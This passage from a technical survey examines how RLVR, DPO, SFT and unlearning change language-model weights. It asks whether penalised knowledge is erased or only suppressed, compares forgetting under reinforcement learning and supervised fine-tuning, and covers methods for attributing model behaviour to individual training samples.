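Mukherjee and colleagues had also suggested that sparse updates might explain why reinforcement learning preserves old abilities better than SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the size, sparsity and rank of the weight changes did not consistently predict forgetting. A better predictor was the change in the model's behaviour, measured as the KL divergence between the old and new models' outputs on the new task. It accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification network and 71 per cent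 in language models.

### Updates that avoid the principal weights

Rounding explains why small changes are invisible, but it may not explain where the visible ones occur. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model influences their location. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest. The principal weights are those in the positions where a matrix rebuilt from only the strongest patterns has its largest entries. RLVR changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and small weights more often. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues call such updates off-principal.

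Some of this pattern follows from rounding alone. Small weights have finer steps in bfloat16, so an update of a given size is more likely to change their stored value. All runs from one starting model also begin with the same small weights, which would produce some overlap between runs even if the 32-bit updates weren't concentrated on particular weights. A comparison with randomly chosen positions doesn't remove this effect.

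The freezing experiment is better evidence because it changes the training itself. Training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70 per cent of the total, made the model's outputs drift from the original at nearly the same pace as full training did, and the model reached comparable accuracy. Training only the principal weights, half of the total, worked worst. The principal weights therefore seem less useful for RLVR, as well as harder to change visibly.

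The overlap between runs makes attribution harder. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five training runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer, about 58 per cent of the weights that changed in either run of a pair changed in both, compared with about 43 per cent expected by chance. If a reward for mathematics and a reward for code change many of the same weights, a change in one of those weights is little evidence of which reward caused it.

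### Why the place of a change is not the place of a fact

Suppose a model computes its scores for two correct answers from the same two weights. The score for Lima as the capital of Peru is the sum of the weights, and the score for Quito as the capital of Ecuador is the first weight minus the second. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are 1.0 and 0.2. Both facts depend on both weights, so neither weight stores Peru's capital by itself.

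Now suppose a penalty has to lower Lima's score by 0.2:

| Change to the two weights | Lima's score | Quito's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 and −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 and 0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The first update changes every weight the model uses for the fact about Ecuador without changing the fact's score, while the second changes only one weight and makes the score worse. A sparse update can therefore harm unrelated knowledge more than a dense one.

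Two weights can keep only two facts fully separate in this way. If a third fact used the first weight alone, its score would drop under either update. Large models appear to represent far more features than they have separate directions for, which researchers call superposition. Some sharing is then unavoidable. According to *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026), Chang and colleagues (2024) found that attribution methods picked out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts.

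A weight's position has no fixed meaning. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues rotated the values inside an attention layer and built the reverse rotation into the next matrix, so that the model gave the same outputs with different weights. They then trained it and compared the positions of the changed weights with those from an ordinary run. The overlap was at chance level in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere. They conclude that the pretrained structure steers the updates. The experiment also shows that the same knowledge can be stored in differently arranged weights, so a map of changed positions from one arrangement can't be used to locate changes in the other.

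Tiny changes also matter because they add up. If a neuron receives 4,096 inputs, each either +1 or −1, through weights of about 0.01 with mixed signs, its value will typically be around 0.64. Suppose every weight moves by a single bfloat16 step, 0.000061, in the direction that raises the neuron's value for one particular set of inputs. Each weight changes by only 0.6 per cent, but the value rises by 4,096 × 0.000061 = 0.25. If the same changes had random signs, the value would typically move by only 0.004. Most of the effect comes from how the signs of the changes match the signs of the inputs, which can't be detected by counting or ranking individual weights.

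There is evidence of such coordination in RLVR. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) replaced the full change in each weight tensor with a single component and kept nearly all of the improvement on the MATH test in three models. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also found the improvement mainly in one component, but that component was a small part of the total change and had to be scaled up to take effect. The paper attributes the rest of the change to safety, robustness and finer adjustments. Whether or not that is correct, the largest part of an update is not necessarily the part that produced the measured skill.

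A changed weight may also help the model bypass a fact rather than store it. The DPO-trained model, for example, kept an ability from pretraining but stopped using it.

### Facts placed in known weights

To check whether training changes the weights that hold a particular fact, an investigator has to know where the fact is. If they use an attribution method to find it, the test measures only whether two methods agree. Boglioni and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the location first. They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups, assigned each group its own random 5 per cent of the eligible weights, and masked the gradients so that text about a group updated only that group's weights.

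They then applied unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen information from a trained model, to three of the groups. For each method, they measured how well the weight changes identified the weights in those groups. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from those groups shows a stronger sign of editing than one from elsewhere, so 0.5 is chance. They tried several signs of editing, including the size of a change and whether it reversed the original training, and reported each method's best score.

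SimNPO is the closest of these methods to the penalties in this report because it uses the unwanted answers as negative examples in a DPO-like objective. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it suppressed the invented email addresses almost as well as OracleGrad, which was given their location in the weights. But SimNPO's location score was only 0.515, and the other two methods without that information scored no better. OracleGrad scored 0.915, as expected, because it could edit only the correct weights.

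Which weights a method changed affected how easily the removed information could be recovered. The researchers briefly trained the edited models on questions about other invented people, then asked for the removed email addresses up to 200 times each. OracleGrad leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO leaked more, and the other two methods leaked many. For phone numbers and driver's licences, however, SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad on this test, so missing the right weights doesn't always leave the information easy to recover.

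The LACUNA researchers tested unlearning, not RLVR, and put the facts in random weights, whereas ordinary training may spread a fact over many more. But the experiment provided the best conditions for comparing weights, because the facts' location was known and the penalty targeted them directly. SimNPO's weight changes were still hardly better than chance at revealing where the email addresses had been stored.

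## Whether stored knowledge is erased, suppressed or left intact

A penalty can erase a fact, suppress it or leave it intact, and a list of changed weights doesn't show which has happened. Suppose that after many penalties a model no longer writes 68 after "17 × 4 =". Training may have erased the fact, so that nothing in the weights produces it any more, or suppressed it, leaving the mechanism that produces it in place but making the answer unlikely. Other facts, such as 17 × 20 = 340, may be intact. An unusual prompt or a little further training can bring back a suppressed fact, but the model would have to learn an erased one from scratch.

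The three tests of stored knowledge should give these results:

| Test | Erased | Suppressed | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Fails in every wording | Fails in the usual wording, but may succeed in others or over many attempts | Succeeds as often as before |
| Probing the activations | Does no better than on a model that never had the fact | Recovers the fact | Recovers the fact |
| Relearning | As slow as in a model that never had the fact | Faster than in such a model | Nothing to relearn |

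Of the three tests, only prompting can distinguish a suppressed fact from an intact one. Prompting can't distinguish a suppressed fact from an erased one. The other two tests can, but both need a comparison model that never had the fact. Researchers can get such a model by using facts about invented people, but pretraining a second large model that has never seen 17 × 4 is too expensive.

### Toxic text in GPT-2 before and after DPO

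*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of suppression inside a network. It examines a tendency to write insults and obscenities, rather than knowledge of a fact, in GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers.

Each layer contains a block of 4,096 neurons, and each neuron has a key vector and a value vector. The inner product of its key and the hidden state determines how active the neuron is. The neuron adds its value vector, scaled by this activation, to the hidden state. If the value vector points towards the output vectors of certain words, those words become more likely whenever the neuron is active.

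To find the neurons that promote toxic text, the researchers trained a probe on 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. It classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. The probe is a direction in the space of hidden states, so they could compare it with every value vector and select the 128 closest to it in direction. These vectors mostly promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of them from the final hidden state lowered the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

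Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on about 6,000 pairs of ordinary and toxic continuations. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, but the toxic vectors hardly changed. Every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its version before training, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

The model avoided toxic text because the hidden state had shifted slightly by the time it reached the toxic neurons, so it matched their keys less well and activated them less. Many small changes to value vectors in earlier layers produced this shift. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the hidden state, but they still contributed to the shift because most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of whatever it adds. No single vector changed noticeably,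 but the contributions add up over thousands of neurons.

To check that the toxic vectors still worked, Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of only seven toxic neurons by ten, which made weak activations strong. Toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO, and the model did not get worse at predicting ordinary text. DPO had therefore left the components that produce toxic text intact. But amplifying toxic neurons might make any model more toxic, so this result doesn't prove that DPO reduced toxicity by quieting them.

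Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested that explanation in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). In each model before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. This produced only 24 per cent of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17 per cent in Mistral-7B, 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, so the changed activations of those neurons account for only part of DPO's effect.

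The rest of the effect came from small shifts throughout the network. Between 52 and 58 per cent of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, while the others contributed more. When the researchers copied only the shifts that reduced toxicity, it fell further than under DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and almost as far in Llama and Gemma. The larger reductions are unsurprising, since the researchers left out the shifts that increased toxicity.

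The correction changes the explanation more than the conclusion. Value vectors in all four models kept a similarity of 0.99 with their earlier versions, which again suggests suppression rather than erasure. But if toxicity depends on neurons throughout the network, a few unchanged toxic vectors do not show that everything producing the behaviour is intact.

### Tracing facts through the network

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked at facts directly. They asked whether post-training, which covers every training stage after pretraining, changes where in the network a model retrieves them. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

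- The model judges a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its hidden states at every layer and token.
- It judges a false statement that differs only in the subject, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
- It judges the false statement again, but this time the researchers replace one hidden state with the corresponding one from the true statement. If the answer moves from "false" towards "true", that hidden state carried information the model used.

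Repeating the last run for every layer and token gives a map of where the fact matters. Du and colleagues averaged these maps over 25 to 487 pairs of statements in each of seven datasets, which included cities, number comparisons and Spanish translations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the base model's maps correlated with the finished Instruct model's at 0.981 to 0.998, and with those of a model given only supervised fine-tuning at 0.979 to 0.998. Results for Mistral-7B were similar.

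The study's Instruct models had gone through every stage of post-training, while the supervised models came from separate projects that had started from the same base models. The difference between the two therefore does not isolate the effect of a reward.

The correlations also look stronger than they are. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set all values in the lower half of the scale to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, which hides small differences. Even so, some positions differed by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The statements were also simple facts that post-training was unlikely to penalise. The result is therefore good evidence that post-training leaves the general route for recalling facts in place, but it reveals little about what happens to a fact that a reward has penalised.

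Du and colleagues also moved hidden states between the base and post-trained models. States from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old way of representing facts and add new ones, so a probe trained on the base model may miss a fact that the post-trained model still has but represents differently.

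### Forgetting under reinforcement learning and SFT

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it under GRPO and SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. GRPO used only a right-or-wrong reward, with no KL penalty. They measured the language models' old abilities with six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, instruction-following and programming.

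Dozens of models were trained with different settings to compare the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. Under GRPO, the old scores stayed almost level while the new skill improved. Under SFT, the old scores fell, most sharply in mathematics, where even small gains in the new skill came with large losses in the old ones.

Their explanation is that on-policy training changes the model's behaviour less. KL divergence on the new task predicted forgetting better than changes in the weights or activations did. In a small image classifier, changes in the activations accounted for only about half of the variation in forgetting.

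The classifier's new task was to label pictures of even digits with any even digit, and pictures of odd digits with any odd digit. Suppose that for one picture of an even digit, it starts with a probability of 0.4 for the label 4, 0.1 for 8 and 0.5 for odd labels. Removing the odd labels and keeping the others in proportion gives 0.8 for 4 and 0.2 for 8. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is log 2 = 0.69. SFT on data that labels every such picture 8 would make the classifier just as accurate, but with a KL divergence of log 10 = 2.30.

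Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the proportional solution is the closest one to the original model with a perfect score, and that policy-gradient training reaches the closest solution under certain conditions. In practice, the softmax rule favours answers that are already likely, so training can end up further away. The best evidence for their account is an SFT run that forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. They had calculated its labels to be perfectly accurate and as close as possible to the original classifier.

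*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) describes a related effect in a simple linear model with one-token answers. Correct demonstrations also carry a preference for one style of answer over others that are equally correct, and in this model, learning that preference can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in four Llama and Qwen models in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained each model on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative loss is an improvement.

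| Model | Trained on | SFT: gain | SFT: loss | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to forgetting, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused heavy forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data greatly reduced it. Chen and colleagues therefore also credit on-policy data with reducing forgetting.

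### Why on-policy training might forget less

Chen and colleagues explain the benefit of on-policy data differently. They picture the model's probability distribution as two hills, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. SFT has to cover every answer in its dataset, so it stretches the new hill and takes probability from the old one. Reinforcement learning trains on answers the model already gives, so it can move the new hill without changing the old one.

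In a simulation with two hills, SFT lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old hill by the time it had learned the new task. Reinforcement learning lost very little, though it began to forget when the new task lay further away. With a single hill, it forgot slightly more than SFT. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) derives a similar advantage for reinforcement learning mathematically, but assumes that the training target explicitly includes the old behaviour, which a reward for a new task usually doesn't.

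The two accounts differ on how much of the forgetting KL divergence explains. Across their small-model runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on MMLU, SFT on its own answers gave a divergence of 39.3 and a drop of 34.6 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers gave a higher divergence of 48.4 but a smaller drop of 28.9 points.

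Later results are also mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned models on school mathematics and found that safety and helpfulness scores fell as KL divergence grew, though they fell less in larger models. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), divergence and forgetting rose together on one dataset but often moved in opposite directions on another. That comparison had only six runs for each model and task, so it is weak evidence on its own.

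*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the KL divergence on the old task's prompts limits how much a model can forget. Divergence on the new task's prompts gives the same protection only if the two sets of prompts are similar. A model trained on chemistry questions could answer them much as before and still have changed its answers in Spanish. KL divergence on the new task is a useful warning sign, but a low value doesn't show that unrelated knowledge is intact.

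### A challenge to the on-policy explanation

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of the forgetting blamed on SFT comes from the choice of training settings. Developers usually pick the settings with the best score on the new task. For tool use with Qwen2.5-7B, an SFT run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points below the best run on the new task but retained 9.27 points more on old abilities.

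Joshi and colleagues also repeated one of the worst cases in the table above, Llama-3.1-8B trained on MMLU. With gentler settings, SFT matched GRPO's gain and lost essentially nothing. Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate in one of their SFT experiments, which reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same gain, even with more training. Joshi and colleagues also changed the batch size, which may explain the different outcomes, because smaller batches give the model more training steps on the same data.

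Their criticism is less damaging to Shenfeld and colleagues, who had already compared the best trade-offs over many settings. But it shows that a model can retain old abilities without on-policy training. On-policy training doesn't guarantee retention either. Joshi and colleagues looked most closely at an on-policy method that trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the correct answer, and this method also caused a great deal of forgetting under aggressive settings. In *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), robot-control models trained by reinforcement learning on one task after another forgot little, but removing any one of several factors, including on-policy data, brought the forgetting back. The most plausible reading is that on-policy training makes forgetting easier to avoid.

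These benchmark scores don't show whether the lost abilities were erased or suppressed. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the circuits (groups of components that work together on a task) in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but the model learned the new task more slowly. Damage to a circuit suggests that some losses go beyond a change in what the model tends to write.

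Other losses look much more like suppression. After SFT on Countdown number puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of conversation, fell from 41.6 per cent to zero. After GRPO on the same puzzles, it was 42.0 per cent. SFT on puzzles is unlikely to have erased everything the model needed for conversation, and the model may have been answering every request as if it were a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which a carefully chosen prompt or a little retraining restored abilities that a model seemed to have lost.

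### Does RLVR add knowledge?

Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model anything new or only makes it more likely to give answers it could already produce. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) count Yue and colleagues (2025) among those who think it mostly works within the base model's existing abilities. The developers of ProRL, a method for unusually long reinforcement learning runs, argue that it can greatly extend a model's reasoning in areas where the base model had little training. Four of them also co-wrote *The Invisible Leash?*.

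A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so strictly no answer is new to it. Wu and colleagues therefore count a question as solvable if at least one of a fixed number of attempts is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. With s = 0.0001 and 8,192 attempts, that chance is 56 per cent.

One study compared the second version of the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL model with the model it was trained from, using up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. Both models solved 2,388 questions and neither solved 793. Only the trained model solved another 48, and only the original model solved another 175. A question that a model rarely answers correctly can count as solved or unsolved by chance, but chance should produce about as many gains as losses.

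Many of the largest improvements were in reliability. On a difficult graph-colouring task, ProRL succeeded on 96 per cent of single attempts, compared with 12 per cent for the starting model, but both solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL succeeded on 28 per cent of single attempts, compared with 4 per cent for the starting model. With 1,024 attempts, ProRL solved only 30 per cent of the questions, while the starting model solved 40 per cent. On three other tasks, however, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead even at the largest number of attempts tested.

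Wu and colleagues mostly checked final answers, not the reasoning behind them, which makes results from large numbers of attempts less reliable. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 8,192 times would have a more than 99.9 per cent chance of hitting the right one at least once. Some of the solutions that seemed to be lost in training may therefore have been lucky guesses by the starting model, which the more consistent trained model stopped making.

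The results so far suggest that RLVR mainly reweights what a model can already do, though a smaller number of gains go beyond anything the starting model has been shown to do. These results come from particular training methods and models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they don't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can do in general.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics dataset with SFT and with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, and SFT kept more solutions available. With one attempt per problem on the Minerva test, DAPO solved 40.8 per cent and SFT 36.0 per cent. With 256 attempts, DAPO solved 55.2 per cent, SFT 66.9 per cent and the untrained model 63.2 per cent. SFT may have done better with many attempts partly because its training answers contained methods the model lacked. A training method can evidently protect unrelated abilities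 well and still narrow the range of solutions a model finds in the subject being trained.

There is some evidence that these lost solutions are suppressed rather than erased. For questions that only the starting model had solved, Wu and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to correct solutions written by other AI systems. On AIME 2024 solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12 after training. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability per token, so that probability fell from 0.59 to 0.47, which is still fairly high. Over 100 tokens, however, the probability of the whole text falls by a factor of (2.12/1.70)¹⁰⁰, or about four billion. A small change at each token can therefore make a long solution too unlikely to appear in practice, even if the model can still produce every step.

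### What an unchanged average can hide

A benchmark average stays the same when gains and losses cancel. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 questions from a section of the LiveBench test before RLVR and 12 afterwards, scoring 24 per cent both times. Only 10 of the questions were the same, because after training the model failed two it had previously solved and solved two others it had missed.

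The average score also barely changes when a model loses a single fact. The MMLU test set in *Retaining by Doing* has 2,042 questions, so losing the answer to one lowers the score by 0.05 points, far less than the noise between training runs. Most of the facts a model stores aren't on any benchmark.

The format of a test can also hide suppression. A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer, so a model that would never write it on its own may still choose it from a list of four. Conversely, a model may know the answer but be marked wrong because training has changed how it formats its replies.

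To find such changes, a developer has to compare the answers to each question before and after training, in more than one wording.

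## Tracing a behaviour back to one training sample

To find the rollouts that caused a model to stop writing out partial products, a developer needs to define each rollout's contribution and estimate it without retraining the model for every rollout.

### Leaving one sample out

The usual definition compares the finished model with the model that the same training would have produced without the sample. Let f be a number that one can measure on a finished model, such as the log-probability it gives to "17 × 20 = 340" as the first line of its answer. With θ for the final weights and θ₋z for the final weights of a run that leaves out sample z, the leave-one-out influence of z is

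f(θ₋z) − f(θ)

If the result is negative, f would have been lower without the sample, so the sample raised f. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to reinforcement learning. It treats each use of a sample in training as a separate occurrence, because the same text can affect a half-trained model differently from a nearly finished one.

Measuring a rollout's effect directly, by retraining without it, is rarely practical. A run of 500 steps with 512 rollouts per step has 256,000 rollouts, and each rollout would need its own retraining run. Two runs also differ by chance, because the model samples different answers each time. Liu and colleagues found that removing one record often changes the final policy too little to distinguish from this random variation. For a small navigation game, they used 256 retraining runs to estimate the effects of single records.

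### Estimating influence from gradients

TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, estimates influence from a single training run. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, adapted it to reinforcement learning. For policy-gradient training, the estimate is

Σ η · A · ⟨∇f, ∇log π(z)⟩

where the sum covers the steps that used the sample z. This is the gradient-overlap rule added up over those steps. It estimates how much the sample raised f, so its sign is the reverse of the leave-one-out influence.

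For example, suppose a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58 and the learning rate is 0.001. Two training steps use the answer, and the dot product of its gradient with ∇f is 40 in one step and 30 in the other. The estimated change in f is −0.0232 − 0.0174 = −0.0406, so the penalty made the line "17 × 20 = 340" about 4 per cent less likely.

This calculation ignores each step's effect on later training. Every later step starts from slightly different weights and computes a slightly different gradient, which can enlarge the original effect or cancel it. This also happens in supervised learning, but in reinforcement learning the changed model also generates different rollouts, which later steps train on.

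### Replay and recollection

There are two ways to define training without a given sample. Replay keeps the later training data recorded in the original run and repeats the updates without the sample. Recollection has the changed model collect new data from that point on. In supervised learning they give the same result, since the dataset doesn't depend on the model. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, proves that for a small change in a sample's weight, the effect under recollection equals the average effect under replay plus a correction for the resulting change in what data the model collects.

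Rege uses a two-armed bandit to show how much the correction matters. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and receives a reward. Here, arm A always gives a reward of 1, while arm B gives the same reward 95 per cent of the time and 0 otherwise. The learner chooses A with probability p, and the quantity of interest, f, is p after two rounds.

The learner keeps track of the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)). After a reward of 1, it adds η/p if it chose A, or subtracts η/(1 − p) if it chose B. A reward of 0 leaves the log-odds unchanged. Dividing by the chosen arm's probability compensates for how seldom the learner tries an unlikely arm.

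In the appendix to Rege's paper, the learner starts with p = 0.25, which is a log-odds of −1.10. It chooses A, receives a reward of 1, and takes a step with η = 0.275. The log-odds rise by 0.275/0.25 = 1.10 to zero, so p becomes 0.5. Rege's proof then requires a learning rate above 1 in the second round and a payout rate for B close to 1. With a learning rate of 1.5 and B's payout at 95 per cent, the second round can go as follows:

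| Second round | Chance with the first update | Chance without it | Final p with the first update | Final p without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 1 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| B, reward 1 | 0.475 | 0.713 | 0.047 | 0.043 |
| B, reward 0 | 0.025 | 0.038 | 0.500 | 0.250 |

With the first update in place, the final p averages 0.511. Replay keeps the chances in the second column but uses the outcomes in the last one, and gives 0.523. By this measure the first reward was slightly harmful, because without it the learner would have ended up choosing the better arm more often. Recollection uses the same outcomes as replay but takes the chances from the third column, and gives 0.288, which would make the first reward very helpful.

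Replay goes wrong because it assumes that the learner would have chosen A in the second round just as often. A learner that still had p = 0.25 would have taken a larger step after choosing A, since 1.5/0.25 is 6 and 1.5/0.5 is 3. But it would probably have chosen B instead, and a reward for B would have pushed it further from A. Rege's formulas give the same signs for a small change in the first reward's weight, with the final p changing at a rate of −0.017 under replay and +0.225 under recollection.

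### A penalty that looks harmful and helps

Rege's verbal explanation of the reversal differs from the proof. In that explanation, the learner tries the worse arm, receives no reward, and therefore moves towards the better one. This can happen under an update rule with a baseline, which language-model training normally uses, but not under the rule in the proof, where a zero reward changes nothing.

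Suppose the baseline is 0.5, so a reward of 0 has an advantage of −0.5. The learner starts at p = 0.25, chooses B and gets a reward of 0. We assume this penalty is strong enough to raise p to 0.5. In the second round, a learning rate of 3 keeps the steps after a reward of 1 the same size as before, and a reward of 0 for B now makes the learner more likely to choose A.

The final p then averages 0.523. Replay without the penalty gives 0.535, which makes the penalty look harmful, but recollection without it gives 0.306. The penalty helped mainly by making the learner try A in the next round, and replay can't show this because it keeps the second-round choices fixed.

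The same could happen with a language model. A penalty on one method of solving 17 × 24 may do little to improve the answer by itself, but it may lead the model to try another method, which later rewards reinforce. An analysis that holds the later rollouts fixed would attribute the whole improvement to those rewards.

### When recorded data can settle the matter

More replays would not solve this problem in general. Rege proves that replay information can be insufficient even with the probability of every possible later dataset and the result of replaying each one.

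The proof uses a case in which the second round alone determines the final result, which is either 1 or 0. With the first update, each result has a probability of 0.50. Without it, the probability of 1 is σ(−γ), where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability and γ describes how the environment responds to the learner. If γ is 2, removing the update lowers the probability of 1 to 0.12, and if γ is −2, removing it raises the probability to 0.88. But the records look identical for both values of γ, and replaying any of them without the first update leaves its result unchanged, so one can't tell from them whether the first update helped.

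A chatbot that learns from live conversations could face this difficulty. Its users may ask different questions as its answers change, and a log from one version doesn't show what they would have asked another version.

The difficulty disappears if the learner affects future data only through its own choice of actions, which Rege calls the action-only case. RLVR on a fixed list of prompts fits this description well. The model's weights affect which answers it writes, but not how the checking program marks a given answer. An investigator can then correct the replay results by multiplying the probability of each recorded future by

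π_changed(actions) / π_original(actions)

with one such ratio for every later choice. In the bandit example, the ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for A and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for B. Applying these weights to the replay outcomes gives 0.288, the same answer as recollection, without collecting any new data. The investigator must know the update rule and the policy, and every future that the changed learner could produce must also have been possible for the original one.

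For a language model, this result mostly shows what is possible in principle. The ratio is a product over every token the model writes after the step in question. If the changed model were 1 per cent more likely to write each of 1,000 tokens, the ratio would be about 21,000, and a training run has many millions of tokens. The method also averages over many possible futures, while a developer usually has a record of only one.

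### Small learning rates

Rege also proves that, in a two-armed bandit with small steps, the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate. Halving the learning rate halves a sample's direct effect but divides the gap by four, so replay becomes a good approximation when the steps are small enough.

The proof requires every probability to stay between some constant c and 1 − c, and the learning rate to stay below c/(1 − c). That limit is always less than 1, which rules out the second step of 1.5 in the example. The bound on the gap is proportional to

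η² · n² / c³

when the learning rate is constant and n rounds remain. If a developer halves the learning rate and trains for twice as many rounds to make up for it, the bound doesn't shrink at all. The factor 1/c³ is also a problem for language models, which give many answers a probability close to zero. It is 1,000 when c is 0.1 and a billion when c is 0.001. Small learning rates are a reason to expect replay to work better in language-model training, but this theorem doesn't show that the gap there is small.

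Rege defines a compromise between replay and full recollection, in which the later data respond to the change for a chosen number of rounds and are then held fixed. The remaining error depends on how far the change spreads through later updates, how strongly the data respond to it, and how much the final results differ. This gives a precise meaning to methods that examine only a few rounds of training.

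### Attribution within one round of PPO

Hu and colleagues avoid the question of later data by limiting attribution to a single round of PPO. In each round, the current policy collects a buffer of records, each containing a situation, the action taken, the reward and the estimated advantage. The training program then makes several updates on that buffer. No new data arrive during these updates, so replay and recollection give the same result for a record's effect on the policy at the end of the round. Hu and colleagues add up the gradient products over the updates.

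They measure influence on two quantities. One is the log-probability of a chosen action, which shows how a particular behaviour formed. The other, a proxy for the total reward, is the average of log π(a|s) · Â over the buffer, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in situation s and Â is its estimated advantage. This average rises when the policy makes actions with positive advantages more likely.

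In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the records that most harmed the estimated total reward often had badly wrong advantages. Hu and colleagues checked these advantages by playing many new continuations from the same points. Many of the harmful records had an advantage with the wrong sign, so training penalised good moves and rewarded bad ones. A value network that fails to detect the mistake in 17 × 4 = 78 causes the same kind of error.

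In a driving simulation, Hu and colleagues tracked which training records most influenced an agent as it learned to slow down behind another car. At first, these records rewarded slowing down or penalised other actions, mostly regardless of the traffic situation. Later, they came from situations similar to the one being tested. Near the end of training, most influence scores were close to zero and dominated by noise. This suggests that early updates are more likely to affect behaviour in unrelated situations, though the evidence comes from one behaviour in a simulator.

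Measuring a record's effect after only one round can also give that effect the wrong sign. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found records that looked harmful after one round but improved performance several rounds later. Local scores also tended to overrate records from late in an episode.

### Following a sample through later rounds

RL-IF, the method that Liu and colleagues developed, follows a sample's effect through several rounds. It starts by asking how the weights would shift if the training step had given the sample slightly less weight. This shift, Δ, has one entry for each weight of the model. If ℓ is the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, and b is the number of samples in the batch, the initial shift is

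Δ = (η/b) · ∇ℓ(z)

Each later update then changes the shift according to

Δ_new = P · Δ_old + S · Δ_start

where Δ_start is the shift at the beginning of the current round, when the policy collected its data. At the end, the inner product of Δ and ∇f gives the estimated influence.

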